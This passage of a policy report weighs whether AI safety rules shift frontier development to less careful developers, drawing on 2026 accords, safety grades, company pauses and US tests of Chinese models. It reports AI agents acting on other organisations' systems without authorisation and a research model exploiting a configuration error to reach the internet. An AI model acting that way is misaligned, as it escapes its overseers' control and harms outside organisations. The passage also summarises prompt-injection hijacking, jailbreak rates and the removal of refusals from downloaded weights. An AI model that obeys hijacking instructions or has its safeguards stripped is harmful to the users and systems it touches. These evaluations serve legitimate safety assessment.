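Ball also proposed a voluntary system in which government-authorised private bodies would certify frontier developers. A developer that joined would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The reward matters because a voluntary scheme without one mostly attracts companies that already do what it requires.

The EU rewards developers that sign its Code of Practice. Signatories face less paperwork and have more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they can also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. On 9 September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no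 Chinese developers.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, eight days after the Commission published it (UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*). It complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported it would. xAI accepted that part of the Code promotes safety, but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

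Meta is still bound by the AI Act even though it refused to sign the Code. The European Commission says companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, and the law firm UGGC Avocats expects them to face stricter checks. As long as the Commission enforces the Act, the Code is therefore a poor example of rules that favor companies that refuse to sign.

Three agreements from autumn 2026 have no such law behind them:

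- **The White House accord** of 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. It calls for independent audits and internal controls, and it keeps the United States on a self-regulatory path, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
- **The Paris Call for AI Safety** of November, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised to build shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks teeth, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.
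- **The Dumfries House Principles** of December, ten principles for responsible development that followed a meeting with King Charles III. Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are among the signatories named by LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

The White House accord has the most specific deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company that misses those dates may be embarrassed but can't be fined under the accord. If the audits proved slow or expensive, a signatory that skipped them would gain time on the others.

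### How careful are the main developers?

The most detailed public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. The Summer 2026 edition, still the latest in early December, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and sent each company a survey, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

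The table shows each company's overall grade, its grades in the three areas closest to the practices that define a careful developer, and its position on the Code of Practice.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | Signed |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- | Signed |
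| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- | Signed, as Google |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | Refused |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D | Not signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D | Not signed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | Not signed |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | Signed |

The top three companies all signed the Code, but so did Mistral, which came last. Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Nationality isn't a reliable guide to the scores either, since the failing companies are American, Chinese and French. Z.ai and Alibaba, both Chinese, scored slightly higher than xAI, which is American.

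If a rule caused Anthropic to lose the lead, the new leader would be a little less careful by this measure if it were OpenAI or Google, and much less careful if it were xAI. A critic who makes the displacement claim therefore needs to say which rival would benefit, because competitors' grades range from C to F.

Binding rules seem to have influenced what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But some of these frameworks lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. xAI's overall grade also fell from a D to an F between the winter and summer editions. Mistral got its F eleven months after the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began, but before the Commission could enforce them.

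The grades have several limitations. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which releases its models with open weights, told AFP the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing them. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so their low grades may partly reflect secrecy. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and some campaign for AI regulation. The overall grade also includes matters such as military work and plans for controlling superhuman AI, which have little to do with whether a company tests its current models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that a grade doesn't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

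Even the best company earned only a C+, and events in 2026 supported the low marks. AI agents from several leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, acted on other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI alone informed more than 100 organisations of such incidents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI and Anthropic were already subject to SB 53 and the AI Act.

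So nobody can assume that covered developers are careful. If they are less careful, h_C in the earlier formula, the risk of their work before a rule, is higher. When uncovered work has a risk of 3 per unit, raising the risk of covered work from 1 to 2 raises the break-even leakage rate for a complete pause from a third to two thirds. Displacement does less damage when the original developers were fairly dangerous, and a rule that improves their practices can reduce risk more.

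Counting incidents won't show which companies are less careful, because a company that reviews its agents' activity and reports what it finds will look worse than one that never checks.

### Companies that paused in 2026

The closest thing to a test of what rivals gain comes from companies that slowed down voluntarily. Anthropic once promised to slow down whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, regardless of what competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and some of the companies made pausing conditional on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary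 system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

A condition about competitors puts the displacement claim into company policy. It assumes that a careless company will overtake a careful one that stops alone. But the condition also suits a company that would rather keep selling, so several companies adopting it isn't independent evidence that the claim is true.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work anyway. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models intended for release. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed to be partly paused, although the companies had no formal agreement.

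OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws in the software.

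Anthropic's longest announced delay began in November. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

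Rivals kept releasing models. During OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November. Google says the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November.

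Competitors didn't wait, but these releases don't show that the pauses helped them. A developer spends months preparing a frontier model, so Anthropic and Google must have done nearly all the work on their September models before OpenAI stopped. If Anthropic's delay benefits Google, the effect should appear in 2027, when Anthropic's next model would otherwise have been ready.

No company has published figures showing that customers or staff left because of a pause. Anthropic's customers could keep using its existing models. Dozens of its engineers who had worked on capabilities joined its security, safeguards and compliance teams, and more than 100 others were still moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Investors put $81.3 billion into Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay, so that sum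 doesn't show how they reacted to it.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He said they led Chinese models by six to twelve months at most. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over Chinese developers. A short pause is therefore more likely to change the order among American companies than to put a Chinese developer ahead, and Anthropic's closest American rivals have the next-best safety grades.

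The delay may also slow Anthropic less than it seems to. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. If that is right, work that used to take a year would take six months without the delay and about seven and a half months with it.

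These pauses are an imperfect guide to the effects of a law. The companies chose when to stop and for how long. OpenAI needed to repair its own security and would have had good reason to do so without any rule. A law would also apply to Google at the same time as Anthropic, so these pauses overstate how much one covered company could gain on another. Because they were short, they probably understate how much an uncovered rival would gain from a long pause.

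### The dispute over pacing

Amodei proposes to solve the problem of stopping alone by having the companies slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, giving developers time to make each one safe and outsiders time to confirm it. He committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside teams with desks, company laptops and nearly as much access as its own risk staff. He also asked the American government to permit some safety discussions between competitors that antitrust law might otherwise forbid (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). In July, more than a thousand people at AI laboratories had asked for a way to set the pace.

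Sam Altman agreed and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on embedded evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days before the essay appeared.

ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw no need for the whole industry to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a model without a general agreement, but not that every company would, and Meta's grade for risk assessment was a D+. In late September, President Trump also said the United States would not slow down.

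In August, the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, attacked the idea of a federal regulator. He called it "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Sacks predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same limits (Fortune (2026)). Queues are a real risk of a licensing system, because a delay burdens a developer far more than paperwork does. But neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

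The technology writer Anton Leicht opposes a pause from a position closer to Amodei's. He argues in *Press Play To Continue* that if only the United States paused, computing power, capital and talent would eventually regroup elsewhere. He doubts that Congress would wait for an international treaty once it had the votes for a domestic pause. But he supports transparency rules, incident reporting and outside audits, followed by narrower rules where the audits find problems. So his objection to a pause does not extend to the sort of law California has passed.

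In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei concluded that voluntary steps were not enough and only a law could ensure widespread compliance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

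The speed limit would be a waiting period. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension. A company that trained three such models a year would wait a total of 42 days under Anthropic's current rule and 180 to 270 days under the proposed law. Under the law, it would do much of its research without its newest model for half to three quarters of the year. That is a far heavier burden than publishing a safety framework, and much closer to the pauses that Belrose, Christiano and Bostrom had in mind.

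Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, UA.News reports. They did not announce a matching delay. OpenAI had also published data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and suggested that companies use it to track the pace of progress. A common measure would help rivals check that they were all slowing down, though perplexity misses abilities that a model gains from later training.

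A law would remove much of the advantage an American company gets from ignoring a voluntary slowdown. As in Laufer and colleagues' model, each company could rely on the others to do their part. But a law wouldn't remove Sacks's worry about developers in other countries. By Amodei's estimate of the lead over Chinese models, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. How much smaller depends on how much faster they work with the new model, and outsiders have little data on that.

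## Are Chinese developers gaining from Western rules, and are they less careful?

Most people who say that safety regulation pushes frontier development to less careful developers have China in mind. In China's case, the claim is true only if Western rules are helping Chinese developers and those developers are less careful than the American companies they are chasing. There is a fair amount of evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, but very little that Western rules are helping them.

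### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were about two months old.

The two estimates differ because they are based on different tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and included some unpublished ones so that developers couldn't have trained on the answers. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 96. On an unpublished programming test, the scores were 44 and 78.

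CAISI combines the tests by estimating how able each model is and how hard each task is. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 per cent chance.

The gap looked a little smaller by summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, or about four for cyber skills alone, which is close to Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months at most. The assessment predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so the gap may have changed since.

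American companies have far more resources than Chinese ones. On the figures given earlier, the United States leads China by about five to one in computing performance and nearly twelve to one in private investment, although the investment figure excludes state funding. China is much stronger in research talent. Abiri cites a finding that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, though many of them worked in the United States.

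### Why the gap narrowed

China did much of its catching up before the West had frontier rules. On the Arena leaderboard, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

One American rule did apply during those months, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests to the government. When DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025, David Sacks argued that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies". But few if any American models had reached the threshold when President Trump revoked the order that month, so it can hardly have held many companies back.

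Chinese developers are not obviously catching up faster since the newer laws began. CAISI's comparison, which runs to April 2026, puts the usual American lead at roughly eight months. Its next assessment puts the lead at six months, but that drop depends on a single model.

Other explanations fit the timing of Chinese developers' gains better than Western rules do. Developers who are behind can read published research and study open models, and they pay less to reach a given level because methods keep improving. Abiri cites an estimate that the cost of matching GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 two years later.

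Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does so much worse at cyberattacks than the leading American models. That would make sense if the models it learned from had refused requests for help with cyberattacks, though nobody outside Moonshot can confirm it.

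If Chinese developers depend on American papers and outputs, a rule that slowed American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers could close some of the gap, but copying alone wouldn't put them ahead. This is a reason to expect a lower leakage rate than if the two groups progressed independently.

Chinese developers also have more money than they used to. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth about $65 billion. Its 2025 revenue of $105 million is below SB 53's threshold, so the law would not require it to publish a safety framework, but that is very unlikely to be why investors valued it at $65 billion.

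Customers have been moving to Chinese models, but price is a more likely reason than Western rules. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. The cost of writing a safety framework is far too small to explain differences that large.

### Chip controls work in the other direction

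American export controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022, affect Chinese developers more directly than any other Western rules. They reduce displacement, because a Chinese company can't take over a cancelled American training run without the chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

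Abiri doubts that the controls work. He points out that DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model with restricted H800 chips and about $6 million in training costs, while American competitors spent roughly $100 million. He acknowledges that the full cost of development was probably much higher. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the controls, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about whether the stricter versions that followed work.

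He also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That is a reason to expect China to make better chips eventually, but it doesn't show how many chips Chinese AI developers can buy now.

Some people in China argue that the controls make AI less safe. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) cites several who said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that a shortage of computing power leaves laboratories with less for testing and evaluation. This is plausible for a company that has to choose between a safety test and a product launch. But people who want the controls lifted have an incentive to say it, and most safety tests need far less computing power than training does.

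### What Chinese law requires

China had binding rules on generative AI two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began, though American critics of regulation often assume that Chinese developers can release whatever they like.

| Rule | In force since | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Filing of algorithms with the regulator |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Security assessment and registration of public services |
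| Labelling | September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| Human-like services | July 2026 | Limits on AI companions, including a ban on AI partners for minors |

The 2023 rules require companies to file their algorithms, pass a security assessment and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Regulators dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and its rule that all output be true. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

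These rules have delayed some products. Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators assessed it, longer than any delay researchers have traced to the AI Act. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. Chinese companies narrowed the gap even though they needed official clearance before launching a chatbot, but they might have narrowed it faster without that requirement.

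China's rules mostly concern the content that AI services produce for the Chinese public. They don't cover a model that a company uses only for research or sells only abroad. Asia Society reports that the authorities still concentrate on information security and political content, and pay less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. A recent amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

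Chinese officials do discuss catastrophic risks in documents that are not legally binding. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, says more about these risks and about open models than the first version, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). A later government white paper named the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as a danger.

Technical standards are moving the same way. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. A national standards committee has set up a working group on AI safety. Its experts have proposed eight standards for AI agent security, six of them for the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Chinese regulators sometimes use voluntary standards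 to judge whether a company has met a legal duty, so these could matter more than they seem to. For now, though, Chinese developers have no binding duty like SB 53's to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes.

### Manus left China, and Beijing objected

Companies also leave China. A start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan developed Manus, an AI agent that can do research or build a website. In 2025 the start-up raised money from the American investor Benchmark, moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion.

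In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began reviewing whether the sale complied with its rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In April the government ordered the companies to undo the deal.

China's AI rules were probably not the main reason Manus moved. The company wanted American investors and customers, and the United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. Manus also relied partly on Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so no frontier development moved with it.

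The case shows that a small AI company can move its headquarters and core staff within months, but also that a determined government can raise *M*, the cost of escaping. A Chinese frontier developer that wants to leave now has to expect Beijing to treat its technology as an export and to object to a foreign buyer.

### Are Chinese developers less careful?

CAISI's harshest results come from its first study of DeepSeek, published in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test involved hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents using American frontier models. With a common jailbreak,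 a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the same model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Private researchers had found similar weaknesses that January. DeepSeek produced harmful content 45 per cent of the time in tests by the company Enkrypt AI, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). The article also noted that jailbreaks work on American models.

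GLM-5.2 did better in 2026, though unevenly:

- None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. Attacks that CAISI developed for each model needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.
- It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
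- It never refused in 10 tasks that asked it to work as an agent and build a program exploiting a software flaw. These tasks had no openly malicious purpose.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so this comparison covers the models' skill, not their tendency to refuse.

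Ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a 10 per cent chance of finishing the attack on each attempt would fail all ten about a third of the time.

A bigger objection is that CAISI belongs to a rival government. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the DeepSeek study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". An agency that reports to him has a reason to choose tests that make Chinese models look bad.

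But CAISI also published findings that favoured Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and DeepSeek V4's low cost. Other researchers can download the models and repeat the public tests. CAICT, a Chinese tester, has also found problems. In July 2025 it assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and rated nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT kept most results anonymous, so customers can't use them to choose the safest company.

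CAISI's comparison may make the Chinese developers look less careful than they are with their own customers. CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards that the public gets, including separate filters that block dangerous requests. But it downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, so the tests left out any filters on Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service. Testing the downloaded weights is a reasonable way to measure the danger, since a criminal can download them too and even remove the refusals that the developer trained into them.

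Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards. Asia Society found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as legal compliance rather than a research priority of their own.

Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round. It also found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the international commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

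Some Chinese organisations do more. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks and results from their own tests. Concordia AI also monitors frontier models independently. Its *AI Safety in China* reported as its main finding for early 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled.

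On this evidence, the leading Chinese developers are less careful than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Z.ai and Alibaba scored slightly above xAI and Mistral in the AI Safety Index, so Chinese developers aren't clearly less careful than every Western company. If development moved from Anthropic to DeepSeek, h_L in the earlier formula would probably be high relative to h_C, while a move from xAI to Z.ai might change little.

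### The security argument for light rules

Some people oppose AI safety rules mainly because they fear that China will overtake the United States in AI. Their argument is strongest when the American lead is short. If American companies are only six to eight months ahead, a rule that delays them by three months uses up much of that lead. An AI system that could break into most computers, or greatly speed up AI research, might give its owner an advantage that a rival six months behind could never reverse. The leading country would also be better placed to negotiate safety rules with everyone else.

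On this view, Chinese models are themselves dangerous. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and treats their open release as a threat to American security. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) notes that national security officials are alarmed by Kimi K3's combination of coding skill, low cost, open weights and missing guardrails. American law can't make Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, add safeguards, though it can restrain American developers such as Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values".

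Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight now and promises to fix any problems after it has won. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead gained by going faster lasts, regulation slows development enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri thinks the American lead won't last because Chinese models catch up within months. He relies heavily on the Arena figures, which measure which answers people prefer and make the gap look smaller than CAISI's tests do. The 2026 results suggest the lead is short but persistent, because American companies keep improving their models while Chinese companies catch up to the earlier ones.

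Supporters of regulation have also used the opposite premise. An early essay, Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, argued that the United States could adopt guardrails because its lead was comfortable. It predicted that export controls would almost certainly leave China without the chips for the next generation of models. That confidence now looks misplaced. Abiri's argument doesn't need a comfortable lead, but it doesn't address a race with a finish line, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the lead has to last only until someone crosses that line.

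The second premise, that regulation causes long delays, is the weakest when applied to existing laws. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires approval before release, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model. Chinese developers caught up even though they faced a stricter clearance system.

Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed companies up, but some of his evidence is poor. He presents a survey about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, as early data on AI regulation. In that survey, 57 per cent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth. His example of British financial start-ups, which got approval 40 per cent faster after testing products under a regulator's supervision, is better but concerns a voluntary scheme. His argument also wouldn't cover a long compulsory delay, such as Amodei's proposed waiting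 period.

Events in 2026 give some support to both sides on the third premise. A lead helped defenders, who began using Mythos Preview in April. In July, Kimi K3 still couldn't produce the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. Defenders therefore had at least three months with a tool that the best open Chinese model couldn't match.

But Anthropic created that advantage by holding its model back, and a duty to test the model first would have been compatible with that. Racing also caused harm, as when American companies' own agents broke into other organisations' systems. Theft could also end a lead overnight. Abiri mentions a 2023 breach in which an intruder obtained internal details of OpenAI's work. A rule requiring developers to protect their weights properly would help preserve the American lead, even if it slowed them slightly.

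Abiri is less helpful on models already outside American control. Regulating American companies would not have changed GLM-5.2's answers to biology questions. To change such answers, the United States needs some influence over Chinese developers, through trade restrictions or an agreement with Beijing.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments began an AI dialogue in May 2026, around the time of a summit in Beijing. Their negotiators discussed AI again in September during trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the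 technology "super intelligence".

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help in practice, because testing before release is one of the areas where Chinese developers seem weakest. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

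Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

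None of this yet binds a developer in either country. AI regulators have no equivalent of the reciprocity between bank regulators, so a Chinese regulator has no obligation to apply California's safety requirements to DeepSeek.

Even without shared rules, the talks could reduce the danger of a race. In both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Stafford and colleagues', less hostile rivals have less reason to gamble on an unsafe system. A warning about an escaped AI agent might also keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American chip restrictions on the day of the meeting. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

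## Do safety rules push AI toward open-weight release?

A model can fall outside a rule even if its developer doesn't relocate. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish the weights of leading models, and a company in Boston or Berlin can download them and run them on its own computers. If safety rules made closed models slower to launch or more annoying to use, more developers might publish their weights, or more customers might switch to models whose weights are already public.

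Uber took a day to truck its cars to Arizona, but published weights can reach every country within hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the maker of a closed model can respond to misuse by monitoring customers, banning some of them, improving the safeguards and, if necessary, withdrawing the model. The maker of an open-weight model gives up these options when it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of their hacking tasks, AISI's testers didn't need to undo its training, because it complied after they repeated the request a few times.

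Two parts of the AI Act fit open-weight models badly. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the EU market. That would end access to a closed model, but the provider of an open-weight model can't delete the copies others have downloaded. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes a version without safeguards usually has none of a provider's duties, though other laws may still apply.

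### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The Act treats some open models more lightly. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of free and open-source models do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, because weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

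The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights.

To qualify, a model needs published weights and, under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying. Research-only licences don't qualify, and neither do licences that require a separate agreement from companies with very many users, as Meta's Llama licences do for those with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer may still sell optional extras such as technical support or a premium version.

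The exemption removes only part of the paperwork, and the highest fixed estimate of compliance costs mentioned earlier was €400,000. A company that could earn hundreds of millions of euros from a closed model would not give it away to save less than that.

Developers avoid more obligations by keeping training below 10^25 operations, because the model then escapes the presumption of systemic risk and, normally, the duties to test for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. Several of the best open-weight models appear to be below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations and DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24, just 3 per cent under it. Such estimates are far too rough for a 3 per cent margin to be good evidence that DeepSeek deliberately stayed under the threshold, and a shortage of chips is enough to explain a training run of that size. A closed model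 of the same size would escape these duties too, so the threshold gives developers a reason to train smaller models but no reason to publish the weights.

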